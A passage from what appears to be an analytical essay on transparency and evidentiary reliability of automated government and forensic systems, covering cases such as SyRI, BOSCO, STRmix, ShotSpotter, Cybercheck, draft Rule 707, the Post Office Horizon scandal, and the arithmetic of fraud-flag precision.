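The judges applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets a state interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. They accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify such a system, and they didn't object to risk profiles as such. They found that SyRI failed the necessity test, which requires a fair balance between the aim and the intrusion.

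The government described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing records, while SyRI's opponents described it as a dragnet that used data mining. The judges couldn't tell what kind of system it was, because the government had withheld the risk model and its indicators so that citizens couldn't adapt their conduct. The government said the inspectorate had validated the model, but gave the court no way to check. The judges also couldn't rule out bias against poorer people or immigrants, which worried them because the government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The analysts' review didn't reassure the judges, because the way the analysts made the final selection was secret too.

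The court concluded that the law was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion. It also objected that no independent body checked beforehand whether a project needed so much data. But it did not require the government to publish the model. It found the secrecy unacceptable "without further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight", so a regulator with full access to the model might have been enough.

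Later accounts sometimes misreport the SyRI case. Currie and Spring, in their study of the British benefits department, write that the court ruled against SyRI for over-targeting immigrants. The court found only a risk of this, which it couldn't assess. JUSTICE and AJC's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a British report, blames SyRI for false accusations against more than 20,000 parents. Those accusations were part of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which involved the tax authority and a separate system.

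### What counts as an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk in an automated assessment. When she asked for an explanation, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good. Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and claimed that anything further was a trade secret.

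The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision about them. A court in Vienna asked what this meant in practice. The court's expert thought CK needed the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to each fact about her, and a year's worth of scores calculated in the same way, so that she could check the company's account.

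In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union required the company to explain, concisely and in plain language, which of CK's data it used and how it used them to reach the result, even if its model was complicated. A description of every step would not be enough, and neither would a formula, which most people couldn't understand. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome.

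Such an explanation helps a person work out which fact to dispute. If CK learned that a different address would have got her the contract, she could check whether the company had her correct address. But she still could not tell whether the company had explained its calculation truthfully, and the contradiction in her case was a good reason to doubt it. The judges dealt with that only in part, by holding that she could obtain the profile the company had actually used and an explanation of why it differed from what she had been told.

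The ruling also changed who decides whether information must stay secret. A company that claims a trade secret has to give the information to the court or the data protection regulator, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The judges held that EU law did not allow Austria's blanket rule, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

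Fraud investigators can refuse to explain a decision more easily than a credit agency can. The right to this explanation covers only solely automated decisions, though under the *SCHUFA* ruling a score can itself count as such a decision if others rely on it heavily. The GDPR also lets governments restrict access to data in order to prevent and detect crime, and Britain has such an exemption. British courts may consider the new EU ruling but don't have to follow it.

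### Source code as a public record

Spain offers poorer households a discount on their electricity bills, and software called BOSCO checks whether applicants qualify. Civio, a non-profit that campaigns for open government, heard from people whom BOSCO seemed to have rejected wrongly. The free software group FSFE (2026) writes that Civio wanted the source code to confirm these accounts and look for other faults.

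Civio asked for the code in 2018. Spain's transparency authority ordered the government to release the technical specification and test results but not the code, which it considered protected as intellectual property. Two lower courts agreed and also objected on security grounds. A ministry official had testified that attackers could study the code for unknown weaknesses and use them to reach linked databases, which recorded people's taxes, disabilities and any domestic violence they had suffered.

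In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) reversed those rulings in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) and ordered the government to provide the code. It held that the government may limit access to public information only when the limit is justified and proportionate in the particular case. It also recognised a principle of "algorithmic transparency", which it considered especially important when software decides on the social rights of people in need.

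Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025) presents the judgment as requiring every public algorithm that affects people's rights to be transparent. The judges wrote that citizens must be able to understand the basic features of such a system, but said only that this *may* require access to its source code.

BOSCO is also an easier case for disclosure than a fraud model. It applies eligibility rules that anyone can read in the legislation, so its code should reveal nothing new about who qualifies. If it does, the programmers have probably made a mistake, and Civio wanted to check for such mistakes. A fraud model's code may contain indicators that appear in no law, and Spain's transparency legislation has a separate exception for inspection and enforcement. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that Civio is preparing requests about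 algorithms in social security and public employment services, which may soon test how far the ruling extends.

### The British benefits department's models

Privacy International, a campaign group, asked the DWP for its fraud software's code and the indicators that mark a claimant as a likely fraudster. The department refused both requests, giving its usual reason, that disclosure would help criminals.

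Jake Hurfurt, a researcher at the campaign group Big Brother Watch, asked for less sensitive documents, the department's data protection impact assessments for any profiling or machine learning by its fraud intelligence service. These assessments set out how an organisation will use personal data and what could go wrong. According to Winson's *First Tier Tribunal scrutinises use of AI by DWP*, the department first refused and then released redacted copies. The information regulator supported the redactions, and Hurfurt appealed to a tribunal. The article covers the hearing but not the tribunal's decision, and describes the case as one of the first to examine a major department's use of AI under freedom of information law.

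Other requesters have had better results by persisting. Currie and Spring found four requests in which the department released documents only after the requester complained to the regulator. People who had asked for the same information without complaining did not receive it. The department also released three versions of one document, each with different redactions. If the department will give information to one member of the public but not another, it is hard to believe that disclosing it would endanger fraud detection.

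The legal campaign group Foxglove spent three years investigating with the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People, which suspected an algorithm was singling out disabled claimants. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that caseworkers review a random mix of high-scoring and low-scoring claims without seeing the scores, much as with the model for benefit advances, and that a person appears to decide each claim. Foxglove ended the case because it had found no evidence that the algorithm was making the decisions.

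Its conclusion that the score doesn't appear to control investigations is less certain. Hiding the score should stop it from influencing the reviewer. But if the department picks high-scoring claims for review more often than others, the score still affects who gets reviewed. If the model gave disabled people higher scores, more of them would then face delays and questions. To rule this out, Foxglove would have needed to know how the department selects claims for the mix.

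None of what Foxglove learned seems useful to a fraudster, and the department has since published similar facts about the advances model. Foxglove argues, reasonably, that the department should have published them before introducing the system.

### Whether disclosure helps fraudsters

The objection that disclosure helps fraudsters avoid detection is serious. Suppose a model treats a bank account opened less than a month before a claim as suspicious. A gang that learns this can open its accounts earlier, and the indicator will then catch mostly honest people who recently changed banks. If the gang also knows the weights and the threshold, it can work out how many suspicious features a claim can have before the model flags it.

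The argument that disclosure helps fraudsters avoid detection applies only to facts that people can change. A fraudster can easily adjust the date of a claim, but it is harder to fake years of tax records. The argument also doesn't apply to indicators that are legal limits, because publishing a limit helps people obey it. Even without disclosure, a gang that submits hundreds of claims may learn a lot from which ones succeed, while an honest claimant can learn only from her own case.

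Agencies tend to raise the objection about a whole system, but it is much stronger for some kinds of information than for others.

| Information | Would it help a fraudster? | Who could reasonably see it |
|---|---|---|
| That the system exists, its purpose and its general data sources | Very little | The public |
| Error rates, validation studies and bias tests | Very little, unless they reveal specific indicators | The public |
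| How staff review flags | Little, apart from details of covert inquiries | The public, with some redactions |
| The claimant's own data | Rarely, unless they reveal an informant or a live investigation | The claimant |
| The main reasons for her flag | Somewhat, if many people compare their answers | The claimant |
| Exact indicators, weights and threshold | Yes, where people can change what the model measures | A judge, a regulator or an expert under a protective order |
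| Source code | It depends on whether the code applies published rules or secret indicators | The public for published rules, otherwise as for indicators |

Some of these judgments are debatable. A validation study showing that a model misses 90% of a certain kind of fraud might encourage people to try that kind of fraud. But the study would also help a tribunal decide how far to trust the flag, and the agency could publish the share of innocent people flagged while disclosing the more revealing results only to the court.

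The objection is also much weaker when the agency doesn't have to publish the information. Hurfurt requested documents that anyone could then read, so his request carried a risk that CK's did not. Winmill's protective order and the European court's procedure for trade secrets both let someone outside the agency test its claims without publishing information that fraudsters could use. Disclosure to a judge alone is less satisfactory, because the claimant can't point out a mistake in something she hasn't seen, and few judges could find an error in a statistical model without an expert's help.

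A claimant may need very little of the sensitive material. To respond to the match from her bank, Anna Reed needs to know the balance the bank reported and that the department counted all of it as hers. She does not need to know the other criteria that the department gives to banks.

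## Tests of reliability before a flag is admitted

A claimant who knows why software flagged her may still have to argue about whether the flag is reliable. Anna Reed's tribunal would hear about her bank match however reliable it was, but jury trials are stricter. An American judge must check that expert evidence is reliable before jurors hear it, because jurors may trust a confident expert or an impressive number too much. English judges presume that a computer was working properly unless someone gives them a reason to doubt it.

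### General acceptance

In 1923 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to let a jury hear that James Frye, who was accused of murder, had passed an early lie detector test based on his blood pressure. It held that a scientific method must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". Several states, including New York, California and Illinois, still use versions of this standard.

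A judge who applies *Frye* asks whether the method is new, which specialists make up the relevant field, and whether most of them accept it. She doesn't have to decide whether the method works. This suits judges without scientific training, but the result can depend on whom she counts as a specialist. Laboratory analysts who use a DNA program every day may all accept it, while computer scientists who study software failures may want more testing. The test can also keep out a sound new method until most specialists accept it, or let in a bad one that practitioners have used for years.

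### Daubert and Rule 702

The US Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Judges now have to assess the method themselves, and the Court suggested five factors for doing so. Most states have adopted this approach or a similar one. The table applies the factors to a face search that prosecutors want to use as proof of identity.

| Factor | What the judge asks | For a face search |
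|---|---|---|
| Testing | Can anyone test the method, and has anyone done so? | Trial searches for people whose identity the testers know |
| Peer review | Have other specialists examined the work? | Published studies with enough detail for others to repeat them |
| Error rate | How often is the method wrong? | How often the first candidate is the wrong person when the picture is a blurred street still |
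| Standards | Do rules control how people use it? | A fixed threshold and limits on editing the picture |
| General acceptance | Do specialists accept it? | Acceptance for identifying someone, not only for finding leads |

None of these factors is required, and the Supreme Court set no maximum error rate. Appeals courts defer to trial judges on these rulings, so two judges can reach different conclusions about the same program.

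Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires the judge to make four findings before admitting expert testimony. Suppose an expert wants to testify that a gunshot detection system located a shot outside a particular house. The testimony must help the jury, perhaps because the location is in dispute. It must rest on sufficient facts or data, such as clear recordings from enough microphones. The principles and methods must be reliable, which here means the system can locate gunfire accurately. Finally, the expert must have applied them reliably to this case. Testimony based on a well-tested system would fail this last requirement if half the microphones were broken that night.

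The party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets each requirement. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, explains that this standard was added to the text in 2023 because many courts had left the requirements for the jury to consider when deciding how much weight to give the testimony.

### DNA software in Gissantaner

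Police in Michigan found a pistol in a chest that belonged to Daniel Gissantaner's housemate. Gissantaner had a felony conviction, so he would be guilty of a crime if the gun was his. The DNA on it came from three people, and the program STRmix attributed about 7% of it to him. It calculated that the mixture was 49 million times more probable if he had contributed than if he hadn't.

Judge Janet Neff appointed two experts, the geneticist Michael Coble and the biologist Dan Krane, in addition to those the parties had called. In 2019 she excluded the result. She was concerned that the program's developers had written much of the research supporting it, and that the state laboratory hadn't adequately tested the program on mixtures like this one.

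The second concern had a respectable scientific basis. In 2016 a council of scientists that advised President Obama had reviewed such programs and found the evidence adequate for three-person mixtures only if the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. Laboratories and STRmix's developers responded with a much larger study, published in 2018, which pooled 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories and included many in which the smallest contributor supplied less than 20%.

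The Sixth Circuit reversed Neff's ruling in *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021). Judge Jeffrey Sutton applied the *Daubert* factors. Laboratories can test STRmix by making mixtures of DNA from known people. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had covered it, and Sutton didn't think it mattered much that the developers had written some of them, because peer review requires only that the reviewers be independent. On error, he cited a study that compared mixtures with about 300,000 people who hadn't contributed to them. STRmix wrongly pointed towards inclusion about 1% of the time, mostly with low ratios. More than 45 American laboratories used it, including the FBI's.

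Sutton treated the remaining disagreement about small contributions as a matter for cross-examination. The program's general reliability seems a fairly easy question on this record. Its reliability for a 7% share is harder to judge, because a study of many mixtures may include few like the one on the gun, and the program could perform well on average but poorly on those. A judge doesn't have to exclude the evidence for that reason, but she should want results for comparable samples before the jury hears a number like 49 million.

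The ruling also differs in emphasis from *Pickett*, decided a month earlier, in which Judge Fasciale treated studies by TrueAllele's own developer as a reason to let the defence see the code. The decisions are compatible because this ruling concerned admissibility and *Pickett* concerned disclosure. But one court can rely on a developer's studies to admit a program while another treats such studies as a reason to disclose its code.

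### Gunshot detection in Hardy

California adds two requirements to *Frye*. The witness must be a properly qualified expert, and the prosecution must show that the people who used the method followed correct procedures in that case. In *People v. Hardy* (2021), the California Court of Appeal held that the trial judge erred by letting prosecutors use ShotSpotter evidence without first holding a hearing on these points.

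Prosecutors could cite courts elsewhere that had admitted such evidence, including Nebraska's Supreme Court in *State v. Hill* (2014). The method of locating a sound by comparing the times at which it reaches several microphones is also not new. But ShotSpotter's software and staff must also tell gunfire from fireworks and backfiring engines, and count the shots. The location method can't show how well they do that, so a court needs tests of the classification as well.

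The trial of Silvon Simmons in Rochester, New York, showed what a hearing might examine. A police officer shot Simmons in 2016 and said that Simmons had fired first. According to the Associated Press, ShotSpotter first attributed the sounds to a helicopter. The company then reclassified them as gunfire, and an employee found an additional shot after police asked for another look. The jury acquitted Simmons of attempted murder but convicted him of possessing a gun. The judge overturned that conviction, citing the unreliability of the ShotSpotter evidence.

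An employee who listens again at an investigator's request knows what answer the investigator hopes for. The employee may be right, but a study of the software's normal output can't establish the error rate of such reviews. Paul Greene, the company's usual expert witness, testified in a 2017 San Francisco trial that its sales and marketing department, not its engineers, had drawn up its accuracy guarantee. A judge who applied the *Daubert* factors would have to set the guaranteed rate aside and ask for a real test.

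### Cybercheck

Cybercheck, sold by the Canadian company Global Intelligence, did much worse when examined. The company told police that the software could search publicly available online data, sometimes months or years after a crime, and determine that a suspect's phone had been near the scene. Its reports listed wireless networks the phone had supposedly contacted. NBC News reported in 2024 that police had used Cybercheck in nearly 8,000 cases across 40 states.

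Adam Mosher, the company's founder, claimed that Cybercheck was more than 90% accurate. To measure this, a tester would need phones whose past locations were known from another source, such as logs kept by volunteers, and would then count how often Cybercheck got those locations wrong. Mosher offered no published study of this kind. The software also didn't keep the data behind its findings, so nobody could check them later. WIRED reported that Cybercheck produced two reports on one murder suspect in Akron, Ohio, that were essentially the same but gave different dates.

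Akron prosecutors had used Cybercheck in earlier murder trials that ended in convictions before defence lawyers began to ask how it worked. One judge there blocked a Cybercheck report because Mosher refused to disclose the method, and a New York judge excluded the product because prosecutors hadn't shown that it was reliable or widely accepted. After defence lawyers accused Mosher of lying under oath about his previous work as an expert witness, Akron prosecutors withdrew Cybercheck reports from a pending murder case.

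The admissibility tests worked in these cases, but only after defence lawyers had checked the evidence. Neither test requires police to examine a product before they buy it, and a defendant who accepted a plea deal because of a Cybercheck report would never have reached a hearing. Cybercheck also came with a witness who called himself an expert, but requiring expert testimony doesn't help much if the expert is the seller and nobody tests what he says.

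### Software output without an expert

*Daubert* and Rule 702 govern expert testimony. If a detective runs a face recognition search and tells the jury that the program identified the defendant, it isn't clear that Rule 702 applies, because she isn't giving her own opinion and may not know how the program works.

Other rules don't fill the gap. The rule against hearsay limits the use of statements made outside court, largely because the other side can't cross-examine whoever made them. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thinks the rule probably doesn't apply to a program, which nobody could cross-examine anyway. The detective must still show that the output is authentic. Under Rule 901(b)(9), she can do this with evidence that the process "produces an accurate result", but the judge needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to accept the claim. Rule 902(13) allows a written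 certificate from a qualified person to replace a witness.

A prosecutor might therefore get a result into evidence more easily through a detective who knows nothing about the software than through a scientist who could explain its faults. The Ninth Circuit had a different justification for refusing to require an expert on Brothers Market's sales patterns, because the judges could examine the transactions themselves, which a jury can't do with a similarity score.

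### The first version of Rule 707

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules responded by drafting a new Rule 707, which it approved for publication in May 2025, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025). Proskauer reports that the vote was eight to one, with the Justice Department against. The draft went out for comment that August.

The draft required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's four requirements if the same conclusion would be subject to that rule coming from a witness. It exempted "simple scientific instruments", a phrase meant for things like scales.

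The committee had received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Only three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Above the Law, a legal news site, noted that plaintiffs' lawyers and lawyers employed by companies, who seldom agree, both objected at a hearing that January.

Many objected that the draft was too broad. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* reports that the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that "machine-generated" would cover surveillance footage, electronic health records and the location data attached to files. Parties would then have to argue about reliability whenever someone offered a routine record. The exemption for simple instruments also invited arguments, because it was unclear which instruments qualified.

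The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported the draft's aims but argued that it would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. A rule that explains how to introduce software output without an expert might persuade lawyers not to call one. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley whose suggestions influenced the draft, replied that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She was right about the present law, and a judge who applies the draft properly would admit less evidence of this kind than current law allows. But the objection is also about lawyers, some of whom might well read a new rule as permission to offer software output without an expert.

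Another group accepted the need for a rule but disliked its dependence on Rule 702. One witness, whose statement appears in the hearing papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), argued that judges shouldn't have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms. The committee's reporter, the law professor who prepares its drafts, worried that an expert who relied on software would then have to satisfy one set of standards for the software and another for her opinion.

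### Whether there is a problem to solve

The sharpest disagreement was between prosecutors and public defenders. Elizabeth Shapiro, for the Justice Department, told the committee in May 2026 that people expected parties to offer AI output without an expert but hadn't yet seen this problem in court. She said judges could already require an expert under their general power to control how parties present evidence. She also warned that many familiar tools now combine AI with older technology, so prosecutors might have to defend methods that courts have accepted for years. The department would prefer to have no Rule 707. According to LexVisio, the American Bar Association also considers the rule redundant.

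Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, replied that her colleagues were already seeing such evidence. Her example was Cellebrite, whose tools copy the contents of phones. A straightforward copy might need no expert, but if police feed the messages into an AI tool that infers who is working with whom, the tool is doing an expert's job. Roth added that a judge could now admit such a conclusion through a witness with no expertise. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* endorses the rule on the similar ground that AI output often functions like expert testimony.

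A shortage of reported rulings is weak evidence that the problem doesn't exist. Most American criminal cases end in plea deals before any judge rules on admissibility, and a defence lawyer with no rule to cite may not object. But the Justice Department is right that a judge who wants an expert can usually demand one, so the rule would matter most when the judge doesn't think to ask for one.

### The redraft of May 2026

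The reporter prepared three versions for the May meeting. One would have required an expert to show the judge that the system was reliable, and another would have required an expert at trial as well. Members preferred a compromise in which a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in "exceptional circumstances" the judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

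The redraft sets out Rule 702's requirements in full instead of referring to them. It also requires reasonable notice to the other side, so that the dispute happens before trial. It exempts facts so well established that a judge can accept them without proof. The reporter's example was a distance taken from Google Maps.

The accompanying note lists questions for the judge. Do the training data represent the population involved in the case? Has anyone validated the system in similar circumstances? What records does it keep, and can somebody reproduce the result? Have independent evaluators had access to it, and has the other side received enough information about how it works? Cybercheck would have failed almost all of these. Under the note, judges should usually exclude the output of systems that nobody can explain, but an expert may be able to get it admitted by describing how the developers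 trained the system and showing that it has a low error rate.

That last point is sensible, because a system can be accurate even if nobody understands how it works, just as a drug-sniffing dog can. But a low overall error rate doesn't show why the system produced this result, so it can't expose a mistake specific to the case. The accused needs the input data and the records to find such a mistake.

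After the judge admits the evidence, a party could still present it to the jury without an expert. The note concedes that this would leave nobody to cross-examine. It suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because it came from a machine. Such a warning may do little, given how often wrong suggestions misled the radiologists in the mammography experiment.

The redraft also replaces "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence", defined as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" to serve objectives set by people. This excludes emails and printouts, but it may also exclude some of the software that has caused the most trouble, including MiDAS and Robodebt. The definition comes from a federal law that also says such systems build models of what they perceive and draw inferences from them, which neither program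 did. Lawyers could argue that their client's tool only did arithmetic and so falls outside the definition. Roth's earlier suggestion, "computer-generated conclusions", might have worked better, because a conclusion can be wrong whatever kind of program produced it.

Rule 707 would not cover most flags, however well it was written, because it applies to evidence at trial, not to a warrant application or a decision to stop a car. Prosecutors who use a face match only as a lead, as in Tybear Miles's case, never have to present it to a jury.

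### The autumn meeting and after

The committee didn't send the redraft forward. The changes were so large that it would have had to publish the rule for comment again. Members agreed unanimously to hear first from technologists and practising lawyers at the autumn meeting, which would also cover a separate draft on deepfakes (convincing forgeries made with AI). Deepfakes raise a question of authenticity, which Rule 707 doesn't address because it is about genuine output that may be wrong.

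The advisors' meeting was scheduled for October 15 in Boston, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). Its purpose, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, was to decide whether either draft was necessary and, if so, how to make it workable. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

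Rule 707 is therefore still a draft. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Until then, a defence lawyer who wants a reliability hearing for software output can argue that the output is in substance an expert opinion, so Rule 702 should apply. She can cite good reasons for this from the committee's work.

### England's presumption that computers work

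England once required proof that a computer was reliable before a document it produced could be admitted as evidence. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, the party relying on the document had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking misuse of the computer had made it inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the document's accuracy.

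In practice this was less demanding than it sounds. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for the computer connected to the shop's tills. She knew how the tills worked and said there had been no trouble with them, and she didn't need to be a computer expert.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. It argued that the section missed the most common cause of error, people entering wrong data. Parties also often relied on records from somebody else's computer and couldn't know whether it had been working. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 without replacing it, so from 2000 the courts fell back on a common law presumption.

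The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a court presumes a computer was operating correctly at the relevant time. If the other side shows that the software may not have been working properly, the party relying on the evidence must prove that it was. This evidential burden is like the one in the English-test cases, except that it falls on the accused first.

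To meet the threshold, the accused needs to show only that the software may have been faulty, but this can be difficult because the best evidence of a fault is usually in error logs and maintenance records that she doesn't hold. She may have to justify a request for them without having seen them.

### Horizon

In 1999 the Post Office began to install Horizon, an accounting system built by a company that became part of Fujitsu. If a local branch held less cash than Horizon showed, the people who ran it had to make up the difference. When they couldn't or wouldn't, the Post Office often prosecuted them itself, as any private organisation can in England. It had secured more than 700 convictions by 2015.

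Seema Misra ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey. Horizon showed a shortfall of £74,609, and the Post Office charged her with theft. She blamed the software. Her expert asked for data that might have revealed a fault but received very little. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, testified for the prosecution. A jury convicted her in 2010, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

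The only evidence of a theft was that Horizon's figure exceeded the cash in the branch. If the figure was wrong, there might have been no missing money. Prosecutors didn't have to begin by proving that the figure was right, and most defendants had no way to show it was wrong. Many pleaded guilty to false accounting because they had signed off balances they couldn't explain and wanted to avoid a theft charge.

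Branch managers fared no better in civil courts. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, Yorkshire, disputed a shortfall of about £26,000 without a lawyer and lost in 2007. The judge ordered him to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

In December 2019, in a civil case brought by 550 claimants, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch records remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. It found that the Post Office had known of serious problems with Horizon but failed to investigate or disclose them. It also found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on the screen as a real loss and leaving the accused to show otherwise. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute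 in 2024.

Lawyers disagree about how much of this to blame on the presumption. The Court of Appeal's ruling rested mainly on the failure to disclose. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office warned that Jenkins knew of bugs he hadn't mentioned in his evidence. If the Post Office had handed over what it and Fujitsu knew, many defendants could have rebutted the presumption. Supporters of the presumption can fairly argue that it assumes an honest prosecutor. But it made the concealment much more effective, because a prosecutor who can rely on it doesn't have to collect the error records before trial to prove that the software works.

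Section 69 might not have saved Misra either. Under *Shephard*, a witness who knew the system could have testified that it was working, and Jenkins was available to do so. Requiring the system's records would be a better safeguard. In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall proposed that anyone who relies on software evidence should first disclose the system's known errors, its audits and how its owner manages changes. If these revealed problems, that party would have to prove that the problems hadn't affected the evidence. Disclosure would take little work for a well-run system, because its owner should already have the documents.

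### The proposals for reform

From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption. It wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, but not evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and the contents of phones. Its examples of software-generated evidence included Horizon and "automated fraud or plagiarism detection software".

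The ministry's decision to put breathalyser readings in the second group is hard to defend. A breathalyser calculates a result from sensor readings, and the coding errors and skipped temperature checks in New Jersey show how that can go wrong. More likely, the ministry left breathalysers out because England prosecutes many drink-drivers and it is worried about the effect on courts that handle large numbers of routine cases. That concern is legitimate, but requiring disclosure of a machine's calibration record would hardly overwhelm those courts.

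The replies included *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (Mason, 2025) and one from Peter Sommer, the digital evidence specialist who had examined the English-test recordings. Probable Futures, an academic project on AI in criminal justice, argued that section 69 and the presumption are both out of date because police now use systems that output probabilities.

That criticism shows a limit of the whole English debate. Asking whether the computer was operating properly makes sense for Horizon, which was broken. But a fraud model can operate exactly as its developers intended and still give an honest claimant a high score, so proof that it was working that day doesn't show how often its flags are right. English judges do examine the reliability of expert opinion in criminal trials, but if a prosecutor offers a score as a computer record, with no expert, the presumption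 covers only whether the computer was working, and not the important question of how often its flags are right.

Members of the House of Lords proposed amendments on computer evidence in February and March 2026, but the presumption appears to remain in force. In September the ministry's page still listed the call for evidence as closed and gave no outcome.

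## Error rates and what courts have asked for

How often a system's flags are right depends on how common the wrongdoing is, how much of it the system catches, and what share of innocent people it flags. Agencies that defend a flag often quote only one of these figures. A judge who hears only that a system flags 5% of honest claimants can't tell whether most of its flags are right, and few judges have asked for the other two figures.

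### Working out precision

Suppose an agency screens 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1,000 (1%) are fraudulent. Its system catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and has a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 of the 99,000 honest ones. Only 900 of the 5,850 flags are correct, so the precision is about 15%.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of frauds that the system catches and *f* the false positive rate:

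precision = (*d* × *b*) ÷ (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The first part is the share of screened claims that are correctly flagged, and the part in the last brackets is the share that are flagged at all. The table holds the system's detection rate at 90% and varies the other two numbers.

| Base rate | False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
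| 1% | 0.1% | 900 | 99 | 90% |
| 2.2% | 5% | 1,980 | 4,890 | 29% |
| 50% | 5% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |

With the same false positive rate of 5%, the software's flags are usually wrong in the first row and almost always right in the last. An agency might face even odds of fraud if it ran the system only on claims that an informant had already reported, but that figure would be far too high for benefit claims in general. The 2.2% in the third row is the level of benefit fraud that ministers gave in the UK Parliament in October 2026, although it is a share of the money paid, not of claims.

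The likelihood ratio gives the same results by a shorter route, and it also lets a tribunal add other evidence. Here the flag is 90 ÷ 5, or 18, times more probable if the claim is fraudulent than if it is honest. The rule is:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

With a base rate of 1%, the odds of fraud start at 1 to 99. Multiplying by 18 gives 18 to 99, or 2 to 11, which is a probability of 2 in 13, or about 15%. If an official then finds that the claimant's bank account also receives someone else's benefits, and this is ten times as common in fraudulent claims as in honest ones, the odds rise to 20 to 11, a probability of about 65%. If the claimant instead produces a document that honest claimants can supply ten times as often as fraudulent ones, the odds fall to 2 to 110, a probability of less than 2%.

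The formula also gives the false positive rate a flag would need to prove a civil case alone. With 900 correct flags, there must be fewer than 900 wrong ones out of 99,000, so the rate must be below about 0.9%. Judges don't decide cases by this arithmetic, and they may want evidence about the individual even when a flag meets that threshold. But if an agency's flags are wrong more often than they are right, an unsupported flag can't show that fraud is more likely than not.

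### The prosecutor's fallacy

The prosecutor's fallacy is the mistake of confusing the probability that the system flags an honest claimant with the probability that a flagged claimant is honest. For example, an official might tell a tribunal that because the system flags only 5% of honest claimants, there is only a 5% chance that this flagged claimant is honest. If 1% of claimants are dishonest, the chance that she is honest is actually 85%.

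The English Court of Appeal explained the mistake in *R v Doheny and Adams* (1996), a DNA case. If one person in a million has the profile found at the scene, about 26 men in the United Kingdom have it. Without any other evidence, the chance that any one of them left the DNA is 1 in 26, although "one in a million" sounds like near certainty. The court held that an expert may tell jurors how rare a profile is, but shouldn't tell them how likely it is that the defendant left the DNA.

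A flag that is wrong 85% of the time is still useful if it has raised the probability of fraud from 1% to 15%, and defence lawyers can make the mistake of dismissing it as worthless. That increase justifies reviewing a claim, but it falls far short of justifying a stop to payments.

Loose labels add to the confusion, as the 1% "false positive rate" in the English-test cases did.

### What a small test can show

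Suppose a company tests its software on 300 honest claims and the software flags none of them. The company may advertise a false positive rate of zero, but software with a true rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of getting the same result. Each honest claim would have a 99% chance of not being flagged, and 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05.

Statisticians usually rule out an error rate only if it would make the observed result less likely than that, so the test is compatible with any rate up to about 1%. When a test produces no errors, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the company would need to test about 3,000 honest claims without an error.

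The difference matters when fraud is rare. In the benefits example, a false positive rate of 1% would produce 990 wrong flags alongside the 900 right ones, for a precision of 48%. A perfect score on 300 claims therefore can't show that most flags are right.

The trials also have to be independent. Ten recordings from each of 30 people aren't 300 independent tests of voice software, because software that misidentifies a voice once will probably misidentify it again. Tests on known fraudsters, however many, measure only how much fraud the system catches.

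### Air passengers and a five-in-six error rate

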